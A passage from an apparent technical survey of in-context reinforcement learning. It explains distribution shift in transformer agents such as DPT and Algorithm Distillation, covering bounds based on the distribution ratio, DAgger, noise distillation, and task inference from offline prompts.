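| 5 | 12% | 99.99% |

Each failure moves the model's estimate in the wrong direction, because the pull adds 2.2 nats and the failure subtracts only 0.41. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities sometimes switches arms early on but soon commits to one permanently. It commits to the better arm in only about 51% of runs.

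The prompts have to change, because the model already predicts the current ones perfectly and more training on them wouldn't help. If the prompts are compliant, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer, so a DPT trained on random prompts should not learn to treat its own actions as evidence about the task. Ortega and colleagues mention another safe case, in which the observations are rich enough to identify the task and the actions add no further information.

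They also show that an agent is doing Thompson sampling if it imitates the expert but updates its beliefs only on the effects of its actions.

Expert distillation may have the same problem. An expert's direct walk in Dark Room shows where the goal is, so an agent trained on such histories that happens to step left may treat that step as evidence that the goal is on the left. This could also help explain the failure to explore, but Laskin and colleagues did not test for it.

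### Measuring the drift with the distribution ratio

Compliant prompts remove self-delusion but can still be very different from those the agent collects. Lin and colleagues measure the difference by comparing the context algorithm with the target algorithm, which is what a perfectly trained model would run. For DPT with compliant prompts, the target is Thompson sampling. The distribution ratio is

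$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\; D_T \sim \mathrm{target}} \left[ \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathrm{target}(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{\mathrm{context}(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)} \right]$$

For a history that the target produced, the product is how many times more likely the history's actions are under the target than under the context algorithm. The expectation averages this product over tasks and histories. It equals 1 if the two algorithms always behave the same way and is larger otherwise. If the target takes an action that the context algorithm never would, the ratio is infinite.

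Their Theorem 6 uses the ratio to bound the loss in reward. Let $V_T$ be an algorithm's expected total reward over $T$ rounds, with every reward between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model $\hat\theta$ trained on $n$ histories satisfies

$$\left| V_T(\hat\theta) - V_T(\mathrm{target}) \right| \le c\, T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}_\Theta T / \delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{real}} \right)$$

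Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}_\Theta$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon_{real}$ measures how far the best model in the class falls short of the target.

Training makes the model accurate on the context algorithm's histories, with an average error that shrinks as $n$ grows. The target produces those histories in different proportions, so the proof weights each error by how much more likely its history is under the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns these weights into the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up the errors over all rounds. The other comes from feedback, since an error in one round can change all the rewards that follow.

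The ratio can grow at an alarming rate. Suppose the context algorithm picks uniformly among five arms, and the target is deterministic, so it has exactly one choice for each history. Every round contributes a factor of $1 / 0.2 = 5$, and

$$\mathcal{R} = 5^T, \qquad 5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

The error term depends on $\mathcal{R}/n$, so even a ten-round task would need almost ten million times as many training histories to match the guarantee for a ratio of 1. At 200 rounds, the ratio has 140 digits, and the theorem provides no useful guarantee.

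Thompson sampling is random, so its ratio grows more slowly at first. If it chooses the five arms with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_5$, the average factor in that round is $5 \sum_j p_j^2$. This is 1 in the first round, when all five arms are equally likely. It is 2 when one arm has probability 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, and it approaches 5 as the sampler becomes certain. Most of the drift therefore comes after the agent starts to succeed.

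For AD, the ratio is exactly 1 because the same algorithm fills the prompts and supplies the actions to predict, which makes every factor in the product 1. A model that imitates this algorithm well will therefore produce prompts like those it trained on. The theorem guarantees only imitation, so if the source algorithm learns badly, the agent will too, however many histories the designers collect. Expert distillation also uses one source for both prompts and actions, but it lacks this guarantee because the expert knows the task, and a model that sees only the history cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour.

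The guarantee for AD also assumes that the recorded history contains everything the source algorithm used. In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues trained the source algorithm with 100 actors, which are copies that explore in parallel and share what they learn. The team saved a separate history for each actor, so one actor's history can show it heading for a goal that another actor found. AD still learned well, so it can work even when this assumption is violated.

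### How pessimistic is the worst case?

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio on a five-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 and 200 rounds. The labels were always the optimal arms, as in DPT. Each model was trained on 100,000 histories. A share $\alpha$ of these came from Thompson sampling and the rest from uniformly random choices, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

Regret got worse as the ratio increased, as the theorem suggests. But the model trained only on random histories performed about as well as Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds. For a deterministic target, the ratio after 30 rounds would be $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$. Thompson sampling's ratio is smaller, but Lin and colleagues still judged that the model had done better than the theory predicted.

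The likely reason is that the theorem ignores any similarity between histories, so its worst case assumes that nothing learned from one history carries over to another. But a network that has learned to compare the arms' average rewards can make the same comparison on a prompt with 25 pulls of one arm, even if it trained on prompts with about six pulls of each. The growing gap after round 30 shows that some of what the network learned did not carry over in this experiment.

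In the theory, a modest share of suitable histories is also enough to limit the ratio. If 10% of the training histories come from Thompson sampling, every history that Thompson sampling can produce is at least a tenth as likely in training as in its own runs, so the ratio is at most 10 regardless of the number of rounds. More generally, if the share is $\alpha$, the ratio is at most $1/\alpha$. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend adding histories from the expert algorithm, or a similar one, when they are available.

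Self-collected prompts can differ from pretraining prompts in length as well as content. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their models did not generalise well to runs with more rounds than in pretraining. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the model only a fixed number of the most recent rounds, in both training and deployment. They tried this on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much stock to order before knowing demand. After pretraining on 100 rounds, the model still placed nearly optimal orders up to round 200.

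### Training on the model's own histories

Thompson sampling is only a stand-in for the trained model, so Wang and colleagues add the model's own histories to its training data. They distinguish two losses, which use the same model and the same labels but different histories:

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{H \sim P_{\tau, f}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t), a_t^*\big), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{H \sim P_{\tau, \mathrm{TF}_\theta}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t), a_t^*\big)$$

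Pretraining minimises $L_f$, the loss on histories in which a fixed function $f$ chose the actions, but deployment depends on $L$, the loss when the model chose them. A low $L_f$ does not by itself ensure a low $L$.

The weights $\theta$ appear twice in the deployment loss because they determine both the model's predictions and the histories it predicts from. Such problems are called performative prediction. For example, drivers who hear a forecast that a road will be clear may fill it. Each time the forecasters retrain on the new traffic, the new forecasts change the traffic again, and the model may swing back and forth without settling.

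Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible sequence model will not do this, because the Bayes-optimal decision function remains the best solution at every stage, whatever histories the model produces. Their argument assumes that the network can represent this function and that training data is unlimited. Real training meets neither condition exactly, but they saw no such instability in their experiments.

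Their method runs for 130 iterations:

1. For the first 50 iterations, train only on histories from $f$, with the optimal action as the label in every round.
2. In each later iteration, draw new tasks and let the current model act in them, recording its histories.
3. Label every round of these histories with the action that would have been optimal.
4. Train on a mixture in which one third of the histories come from $f$ and two thirds from the model, then repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

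The labels make this different from simple imitation. If the model wastes ten rounds on a bad arm, the training data now contains that prompt and the right way to continue. The model also chooses its actions without hidden knowledge of the task, so these histories give it practice in not treating its own choices as evidence.

Wang and colleagues support the mixture with a bound. Let $\kappa$ be the share of histories from $f$, and let $\tilde\theta$ be the earlier version of the model that generated the others. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

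$$L(\hat\theta) \le \hat{L}(\hat\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Comp}}{nT}} + O\!\left( \kappa T\, W_1(P_f, P_{\hat\theta}) + (1-\kappa) T\, W_1(P_{\tilde\theta}, P_{\hat\theta}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nT}} \right)$$

$\hat{L}$ is the loss on the training data, and $\mathrm{Comp}$ measures the complexity of the model class. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, here averaged over tasks. It measures how far the histories in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. If the model changes little between iterations, its earlier histories resemble its later ones, so the term with $1-\kappa$ is small. Lowering $\kappa$ puts more weight on that term.

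Unlike the distribution ratio, the Wasserstein distance stays finite even when the two sources share no histories, but using it requires assuming that similar histories lead to similar losses. The constant in this assumption is hidden in the $O(\cdot)$ and may be very large for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues offer the bound to explain the method rather than to predict the error.

### What mixed training achieved, and what it costs

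To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training histories after iteration 50 included some generated by the model itself. After every iteration, they measured regret on 128 randomly drawn pricing tasks. The models trained partly on their own histories had lower regret, as they did in linear bandits, in the newsvendor problem, and with the DPT architecture on a 20-armed bandit. The researchers also plotted histories from successive versions of a model in two dimensions. These moved closer to the histories of the Bayes-optimal decision function as the model continued training on its own.

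They then varied the mixture on a bandit. Final performance was about the same when 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories came from $f$, but it declined at 90%. A designer therefore does not need to find the exact proportion, though having only 10% come from the model itself was not enough. In another comparison, they generated the histories that did not come from the model with $f$, UCB or an equal mixture of the two, and all three models ended up with similar regret.

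The training curves don't show whether the models trained on $f$ alone suffered from unfamiliar prompts, self-delusion or both, because mixed training counteracts both. Self-delusion is a possible cause because $f$ in these experiments was the optimal action plus random noise, so its histories leaked information about the task. Training on UCB histories alone would have separated the two causes, since UCB has no hidden knowledge to leak, but every run in the comparison of sources also included the model's own histories.

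Mixed training also takes a lot of computation. A program can generate histories from $f$ in advance, and Wang and colleagues prepared a pool of a million. The model's own histories go out of date as it changes, and for each one it must make up to 100 decisions in sequence, because each decision depends on the previous reward. To limit the computation, they cut the number of histories per iteration from 96,000 to 960 in the mixed phase, and the model generated 640 of those. They also began with histories of 20 rounds and gradually extended them to 100.

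The need for a simulator may matter more than the computing time. Training requires a reward for whatever action the model chooses, and the optimal action as the label. Both are easy to compute in pricing or bandit problems with known formulas. A company with only old sales records can't find out what would have happened at the prices its model would have set. Pong and colleagues relaxed part of this requirement by having a learned model fill in the rewards, but their agent still had to act in the environment.

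### When the ideal predictor explores too little

Mixed training brings the model closer to the Bayes-optimal decision function, but in some problems that function performs poorly as an agent. In the pricing example, for instance, the model charges 1.5 forever even though it processes its prompt correctly, so unfamiliar prompts do not cause the failure.

Wang and colleagues give a second example with a linear bandit. An action is a pair of numbers, and its mean reward is either the first number or the second, with equal probability. The optimal actions in the two tasks are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A model trained with squared error outputs their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. This action has a mean reward of 0.5 in both tasks, so the reward can't tell them apart, and the model repeats the action in every round. The best action would earn 1, and the regret after $T$ rounds is

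$$R(T) = \frac{T}{2}$$

Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ means the agent never learns. The example needs a small repair, because Wang and colleagues let both numbers range from −1 to 1, which allows the action $(1, 1)$, and this action is optimal in both tasks. If actions must lie within a circle of radius 1, as in their experiments, each task has its own unique optimal action and the calculation is the same.

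Letting the model generate more of its own training histories would not help here, because they would all contain the same uninformative action and the average would still be the best prediction for each. To fix this, the agent has to act differently, for instance by taking a random action in a small fraction of rounds.

Imperfect training can have the same effect as deliberate exploration. For a set of $k$ equally likely tasks, and under some further conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that

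$$\mathrm{Regret} \le O\!\left( \Delta_{exploit}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{explore}} \right)$$

where $\Delta_{exploit}$ is the most reward per round that the trained model gives up compared with the ideal predictor, and $\Delta_{explore}$ is the least information per round that its actions yield about which task is the true one. In the linear bandit, the ideal predictor's action yields no information at all. Suppose the trained model adds independent noise between −1 and 1 to both numbers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The noise costs nothing on average, because the mean reward is linear, and each round now yields at least a third of a nat. After ten rounds, the evidence favours the true task by about 28 to 1.

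This is a favourable case, because errors in a real network may not cancel out. If they add a fixed amount of regret each round, the first term still grows in proportion to $T$. Wang and colleagues describe their conditions as a simplified model, and report that none of their trained transformers showed linear regret.

Wang and colleagues did find a milder version of the problem. In a linear bandit with four possible tasks, exact posterior averaging approached the optimal action more slowly than either posterior sampling or the trained transformer. But in their main tests, which lasted 100 rounds, the transformers had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling. The researchers attribute this partly to what the models had learned about the task distribution and partly to the models' greedier choices, which can help in a short run because there is less time to benefit from exploration.

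## What happens when the agent reaches states that pretraining rarely asked about?

A model can answer its pretraining queries almost perfectly and still make frequent mistakes in the states where a deployed agent spends its time. To isolate this effect, suppose the task and the prompt stay fixed and only the states differ. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the model picks a wrong action in state $s$, $q(s)$ the probability that pretraining queries $s$, and $d(s)$ the share of its steps that the deployed agent spends there. The agent's average error per step is

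$$\sum_s d(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{d(s)}{q(s)}\,e(s) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d(s)}{q(s)} \times \sum_s q(s)\,e(s)$$

The last sum is the average pretraining error, so the deployed error is at most this average times the largest ratio of visitation to query probability. This ratio plays the same role for states as the distribution ratio does for histories, but it is much easier to control. It compares the probabilities of single states instead of multiplying ratios over a whole history, so it need not grow rapidly as episodes get longer.

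### Uniform queries in Dark Room

Lee and colleagues drew query states uniformly from the 100 squares, so $q(s) = 0.01$ everywhere. If the trained model has an average error of 0.001, the errors on the 100 squares add up to 0.1. All of that error could fall on one square, where the model would then err one time in ten. If that square is the goal, where a perfect agent would spend 90 of its 100 steps, the ratio of visit frequency to query frequency is $0.9 / 0.01 = 90$, and the bound on the deployed error is $90 \times 0.001 = 0.09$.

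Mistakes on the goal square reduce the reward only slightly, though. The agent steps off the square about once in ten steps and returns on the next step, so it collects a reward of about 82 instead of 90.

The same error could instead occur on a square that the agent crosses once on its way to the goal, beside a pit that ends the episode. The square accounts for 1% of both the agent's steps and the queries, so the two distributions match there. But the agent still falls into the pit in one episode out of ten, which reduces its reward by 9 on average. The bound limits how often the agent errs, but the loss also depends on whether the agent can recover.

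With uniform queries, the ratio can never exceed the number of states, because an agent can at most spend all of its time in one state. A factor of 100 is tolerable in Dark Room, but in larger problems the limit is too high to be useful. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained agents on MiniHack, a set of dungeon games whose map is a 21 by 79 grid of symbols. With 5,992 kinds of symbol, more than $10^{6000}$ different grids are possible, and almost none would occur in a game. Designers of such agents therefore have to train them on states that some policy visits.

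### Queries from an expert's path

Using an expert's policy, the obvious choice, makes $q(s) = 0$ at every state the expert never visits, so the ratio becomes infinite if the agent can reach any of those states.

A different argument still limits the damage. Suppose the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's states, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The first mistake can occur at any of the $H$ steps, with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ each time. It may take the agent somewhere unfamiliar and spoil every remaining step, of which there are at most $H$. The extra cost is therefore at most

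$$H \times \epsilon \times H = H^2 \epsilon$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound in this way. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound on expected cost is 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later states.

The quadratic growth in the proof can actually occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, reading the correct previous item in training but its own previous output in testing. By their formula, a training error of 0.001 can lead to an average of 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items and 17.7 in a sequence of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes.

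AD is less exposed to this problem than plain imitation of an expert, because its training histories include the source algorithm's poor early episodes. DPT's designers can avoid it by querying states off the expert's path, if they can find and label such states.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a model whose error is low in the states it reaches itself. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error in those states, and let $u$ be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

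$$u H \epsilon$$

On the goal square in Dark Room, $u$ is 1 because the expert would step straight back after a mistake. Beside the pit, $u$ is about 90. The bound grows only linearly with the episode length $H$ if the expert can always recover within a few steps, but it becomes quadratic again if some mistakes are irreversible, because $u$ can then be as large as $H$.

To get a low error in the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

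1. Record the expert's behaviour and train a first policy on it.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

Training uses the states that the learner itself visits, which keeps the ratio of visitation probability to query probability from becoming extreme. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts in their mixed training.

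One experiment with DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A policy trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images per iteration, and after 15 iterations the kart no longer fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no examples to follow. DAgger added examples from those places, and the resulting policy did much better.

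Following the learner too closely can also waste data. In the standard version, Mario covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of about 4,250. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert kept control part of the time in the early iterations. Ross and colleagues suggest that the standard version collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same spot.

DAgger needs an expert that can label any state on request. DPT's designers have such an expert if they can compute the optimal policy, and they could use it to label the states their agent visits in trial runs. A file of recorded demonstrations is not enough, because it contains no labels for new states.

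### Putting whole demonstrations in the prompt

Raparthy and colleagues tried to prepare an agent for unfamiliar states without relabelling anything. They trained transformers on 12 MiniHack tasks and tested them on four others, and did the same with Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Each task has many levels with different random layouts. The prompt held up to seven complete expert demonstrations of the level the agent was about to play, so the agent had to imitate an expert in a new task but did not have to explore.

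They chose whole trajectories because an agent rarely meets the same state twice within an episode, so its recent steps give it little guidance on what to do next. A full demonstration is more likely to include a state similar to the current one. To test this, they trained one model on single trajectories and another on sequences of several, all from the same MiniHack task. Both models then received one demonstration of Labyrinth, a new task in which reaching the goal earns 1 and bumping into walls carries a small penalty. The model trained on sequences of several trajectories scored 0.780 on average, and the model trained on single trajectories scored −0.323. The demonstration helped most when every training sequence contained at least two trajectories from the same level, so that the model could learn to use one to predict the other.

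If nothing in a game is random, an agent can succeed by repeating the demonstration move for move. Raparthy and colleagues prevented this with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the one it chose. The probability was 0.2 in the main Procgen tests, and a run with 0.3 led to the same conclusions. They compared the transformer with a lookup table that finds the current state in the demonstration and copies the expert's action. The table would be perfect in a game without randomness, but it has no action to copy once a sticky action has pushed the agent into a state that the demonstration lacks. With at least one demonstration, the transformer outperformed the table on the new MiniHack tasks. In Procgen, the table was competitive only in Plunder.

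Sticky actions also helped in training. Raparthy and colleagues trained one model on demonstrations with a stickiness of 0.1 and another on demonstrations without any. The model trained with sticky actions did better on Labyrinth whether or not the test used them. They argue that without randomness the trajectories from one level are identical, so the model learns only to copy. The bound suggests another reason, which is that each sticky action moves the expert off its path, so the data shows the expert recovering from a state it would not otherwise visit.

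### More training tasks, and mistakes that cannot be undone

Raparthy and colleagues also varied the number of MiniHack training tasks between 1, 4, 8 and 12, while keeping the total at about 100,000 levels. Scores on five unseen tasks rose between 1 and 8 tasks and then levelled off. Because the amount of data stayed about the same, the improvement must come from which tasks were included, though not necessarily from how many there were. The set of eight tasks included a 9 by 9 maze that the smaller sets lacked, and two of the five test tasks were larger mazes of the same kind. The model trained on 12 tasks, including the small maze, did well in the larger mazes even though it often departed from the demonstrated actions, so it was probably relying on what it had learned in training.

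In some games the agent used its demonstration correctly and still failed. Raparthy and colleagues measured how often it matched the expert's action in states that appeared in the demonstration. In River, where the agent must use boulders to build a crossing, and in a memory task with four possible paths, it matched the expert often but earned little reward. They attribute this to small mistakes that led to states the agent could not recover from, which corresponds to a large $u$. River is also on their list of training tasks, and the model did poorly on new levels of it in that setting too, so an unfamiliar task cannot fully explain the failure.

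### Adding noise to a demonstrator

Noise distillation creates the detours on purpose. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, developed it so that AD would not need the learning histories of many separately trained agents. They run a single demonstrator policy and replace its action with a random one with probability $p$, which starts at 1 and falls a little after every step until it reaches 0. The behaviour gradually improves from random to expert, as it would in a learning history, although no agent is learning during the run. They then train a transformer on these synthetic histories, as in AD.

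The random moves take the demonstrator to many more states than it would visit without them. As $p$ falls, the histories increasingly show it heading for the goal from these states. In the 9 by 9 version of Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues trained the agent on 65 goals, and it learned to find the other 16 from its own interactions. The method also worked in Watermaze and in Key-to-Door, a grid where the agent must find an invisible key and then a door.

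The agent could even outperform its demonstrator. Zisman and colleagues tested this by stopping the noise reduction before it reached zero, so that even the best behaviour in the data was poor. In Dark Room, this behaviour earned an average of 6.36 per episode, about 40% of the optimum, and the trained agent earned 14.08. The score rose from 1.0 to 1.74 out of a possible 2 in Key-to-Door, and from 0.52 to 0.92 in Watermaze. One likely reason is that random actions cancel out over many examples. If $p$ is 0.5 and the random action is drawn uniformly from Dark Room's five, the recorded action matches the demonstrator's choice 60% of the time and each of the other four appears 10% of the time, so the demonstrator's choice remains the most likely prediction.

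Noise cannot provide examples of states that it almost never reaches. When the rewards in the Key-to-Door data reached only 15% of the maximum, the agent learned to find the key but not the door, because the histories contained too few successful visits to the door. Decaying the noise over 2,000 episodes per task worked best in this environment. With 200 episodes, the data probably contained too little exploration, and with 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement may have been too slow for the model to detect within its context.

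The method also has a conflict between covering more states and having good labels. When $p$ is near 1, the histories cover the most states, but the action to predict is almost pure noise and matches the demonstrator's choice in only about 20% of cases. When $p$ is near 0, the labels are good, but the states are mostly on the demonstrator's path. Relabelling removes this conflict. The noisy policy still determines which states are visited, but the model trains on the action that the demonstrator would have taken there without noise. DAgger labels states in the same way, but reaches them through the learner's own mistakes instead of random noise. Zisman and colleagues trained on the noisy actions, whereas Polubarov and colleagues added relabelling in Vintix II.

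Relabelling corrects the targets but not the prompts. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the demonstrator was a program with access to the goal's location, so the prompts are not compliant and could lead to self-delusion. The noise makes the demonstrator's actions less informative about that location, which may be why the agents still learned to find new goals.

### When the room contains obstacles

Noise distillation did worse in a test with safety costs. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) added 25 invisible obstacles to a 9 by 9 Dark Room, with a cost of 1 each time the agent steps on one. They trained one model on the learning histories of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits such costs, and another on an optimal policy with added noise. The model trained on learning histories improved over its test episodes, but the noise-trained model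 failed to generalise to the test rooms.

Moeini and colleagues argue that the noise produced random variation instead of structured exploration, so the histories never showed how to learn to avoid obstacles. This is plausible because a single reward reveals where the goal is, whereas the agent has to discover many obstacles one at a time. A real learner avoids an obstacle after hitting it, but an optimal policy with added noise already avoids obstacles it has never hit, and it hits fewer over time only because the noise decreases.

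The comparison does not establish that safety costs were the cause. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the room in training and near the edge in testing, so the tasks changed along with the states the agent had to cross. Zisman and colleagues scattered their training and test goals over the same room. Moeini and colleagues ran this comparison in one environment and did not try relabelling, which would have given the model good actions in the states the agent reached because of the noise.

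The paper's method trains the model directly by reinforcement learning, so the model trains on the states it reaches itself. This model adapted faster in the room with obstacles than the one trained on real learning histories. It needed about 1 million steps of interaction in pretraining, compared with about 4 million to collect and use those histories.

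## What happens when someone else collected or altered the prompt?

In offline deployment, the agent receives one fixed prompt and cannot collect more data to check it. The prompt may come from a random, weak or expert policy, and the agent often isn't told which. If the source is hostile, even the recorded rewards may be false.

DPT performs well after some changes in the source of its prompts. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues pretrained it only on random prompts, but it performed close to optimally with expert prompts for held-out goals. With random prompts, it earned 61.5 per episode on average, although the policy that produced them earned 1.1. AD also did well with expert prompts but fell behind DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AD learning to infer a better policy than the one in its prompt, but not necessarily the best one.

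### Expert actions as evidence

An expert's prompt in Dark Room shows the reward at the goal, so the agent has no need to know that an expert collected it. In a bandit, the same knowledge can change the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by pretraining two models on five-armed bandits. In both cases, they drew the actions in each prompt with probabilities

$$p = (1-\omega)\, p_{random} + \omega\, p_{single}$$

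where $p_{random}$ is a random set of action frequencies and $p_{single}$ puts all its weight on one arm. The mixing weight $\omega$ varied from prompt to prompt. For the basic DPT, the single arm was a random one. For the second model, DPT-Exp, it was always the best arm, so the prompts contained varying shares of expert actions.

The test prompts had $\omega$ fixed at 0, 0.5 or 1. DPT behaved like Thompson sampling on all of them. DPT-Exp behaved like LCB, an algorithm that penalises arms with few pulls, and did better than DPT on expert-biased prompts. LCB suits such data because an expert pulls good arms often.

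Suppose $\omega = 1$ and the prompt contains 500 pulls of one arm, with an average reward of 0.6. Under the basic pretraining distribution, the choice of arm carries no information, so the probability that this arm is best is the probability that all four untried arms have means below 0.6, which is $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$. Each untried arm has a probability of about 0.22 of being best, so an exact DPT would switch to one of them, as it would whenever the average is below about 0.67. If an expert collected the prompt, every such switch is a mistake, and these mistakes would occur in about 13% of tasks.

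An exact DPT-Exp would stay with the arm, because in its pretraining a prompt with only one arm almost always came from the expert. It would also stay if the average were 0.2, but if the source had picked the arm at random, an arm with that average would be best in only 1 case in 600. Lee and colleagues never biased their test mixtures towards bad arms, so their experiment measures how much a correct assumption about the source helps, but not how much a wrong one hurts.

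### Training data from policies suited to each task

Stored training data often comes from an expert for each task and includes no failures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* that such task-dependent data collection, which breaks compliance, can make a mismatch unavoidable. They showed that for some problems, every agent that chooses only actions found in the data will see rewards or state changes with different probabilities in deployment than in training.

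Their example has $v$ tasks and $v$ actions, where $v$ is at least 3. Action $a_i$ pays 1 in task $i$ and 0 in all others, and the data collector for task $i$ always takes $a_i$. Before the agent has learned anything about its task,

$$P_{data}(r = 1 \mid a_i) = 1, \qquad P_{deploy}(r = 1 \mid a_i) = \frac{1}{v}$$

Every action in the dataset succeeded, so an evaluation on this data predicts a total reward of $v$ over $v$ attempts. In deployment, the agent's best strategy is to try the actions one by one until one succeeds and then repeat it, which earns $(v+1)/2$ on average. With ten tasks, the predicted reward is 10, but the best possible average is 5.5.

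This is the same self-delusion as in the box example, but with more boxes. There is also a second problem, because after its first failure the agent's history contains a reward of 0, which appears in no training history.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose ignoring episodes that don't resemble the training data. The agent samples a guess about the task, acts on it for an episode, and keeps the episode only if it is similar enough. Otherwise, the agent samples another guess. They tried three measures of similarity, and one based on the episode's total reward worked well in complex problems. With this filter, their method clearly outperformed other online methods on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 robotic manipulation tasks, and matched or beat methods that received expert prompts.

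However, filtering discards information. In the example, each failure rules out one task. An agent that discards its failures and draws each guess afresh may repeat a failed action, and with ten tasks it would earn about 4.1 over ten attempts instead of 5.5. That is still better than giving the model a history it cannot interpret.

### Inferring the task from what happened

The reverse problem arises when the prompt comes from a policy suited to a different task. In *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022), a policy trained on an arbitrary task collected the prompt for each test task. All the methods did worse than with familiar prompts. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, where a simulated robot must run at an unknown target speed, Offline PEARL and FOCAL almost failed to identify the task. A comparison method trained with the true task labels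 did not get worse there, which suggests that the prompts still contained enough information to identify the task.

Suppose the reward is the negative absolute difference between a robot's speed and a target speed. In training, each prompt comes from a policy that runs at about the target speed, so a model can identify the task from the speed alone. If a policy trained for speed 1 then collects a prompt in a task with target 3, the model will probably infer a target of 1. The recorded reward of −2 rules out that target, but the model may not have learned to use rewards because speed was enough to identify the task in training.

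Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by leaving the actions' origin out of the calculation. Most earlier methods train an encoder to approximate the posterior under the training distribution, so the encoder also absorbs the habits of the policies that collected the data. Behaviour-agnostic task inference (BATI) uses a model of the dynamics and looks for the task that makes the recorded outcomes most likely. BATI searches over learned task representations, but the principle is clearer when written for tasks:

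$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \left[ R_\tau(r_i \mid s_i, a_i)\; T_\tau(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \right]$$

Each term measures how well a task explains the result of an action, given that someone took it, and doesn't include the probability of taking the action. In the running example, a reward of −2 at speed 1 indicates a target of 3, no matter who was in control. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot control, Ma and colleagues found that BATI interpreted unfamiliar prompts effectively and outperformed other methods, even with a lot of noise added to the environment.

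Other researchers keep the encoder and change its training. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty that makes the collector's actions hard to predict from the task representation. The penalty also improved results in MuJoCo on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If each task has its own expert, the penalty cannot remove all information about the collector's actions, because anything that identifies the task also helps predict that expert's actions.

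Ignoring the collector has two drawbacks. If the collector was an expert, its choices are valuable evidence, as DPT-Exp shows, and BATI discards them. And if the outcomes carry little information, the agent has no other evidence about the task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies sparse rewards as a case where this is likely. For instance, a Dark Room prompt that never reaches the goal only rules out the squares it visited.

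### When the labels are weak too

So far the prompts have varied while the labels stayed optimal. Slightly imperfect labels seem to do little harm. When Lee and colleagues took both prompts and labels from PPO agents trained on each Dark Room task, the resulting model did about as well as the original DPT. But those agents had learned their tasks. A company's old records may contain only mediocre decisions, and a model trained to predict them will learn to make similar ones.

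Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, address this by giving better actions more weight. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) learns to predict the recorded actions, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \exp\!\left( \frac{A^b_\tau(s,a)}{\eta} \right) \log M_\theta(a \mid s, D) \right]$$

The advantage $A^b_\tau(s,a)$ is how much more reward the action brings than the collector's average choice in that state, assuming the collector takes over again afterwards. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. The best solution is proportional to

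$$\pi^b_\tau(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{A^b_\tau(s,a)}{\eta} \right)$$

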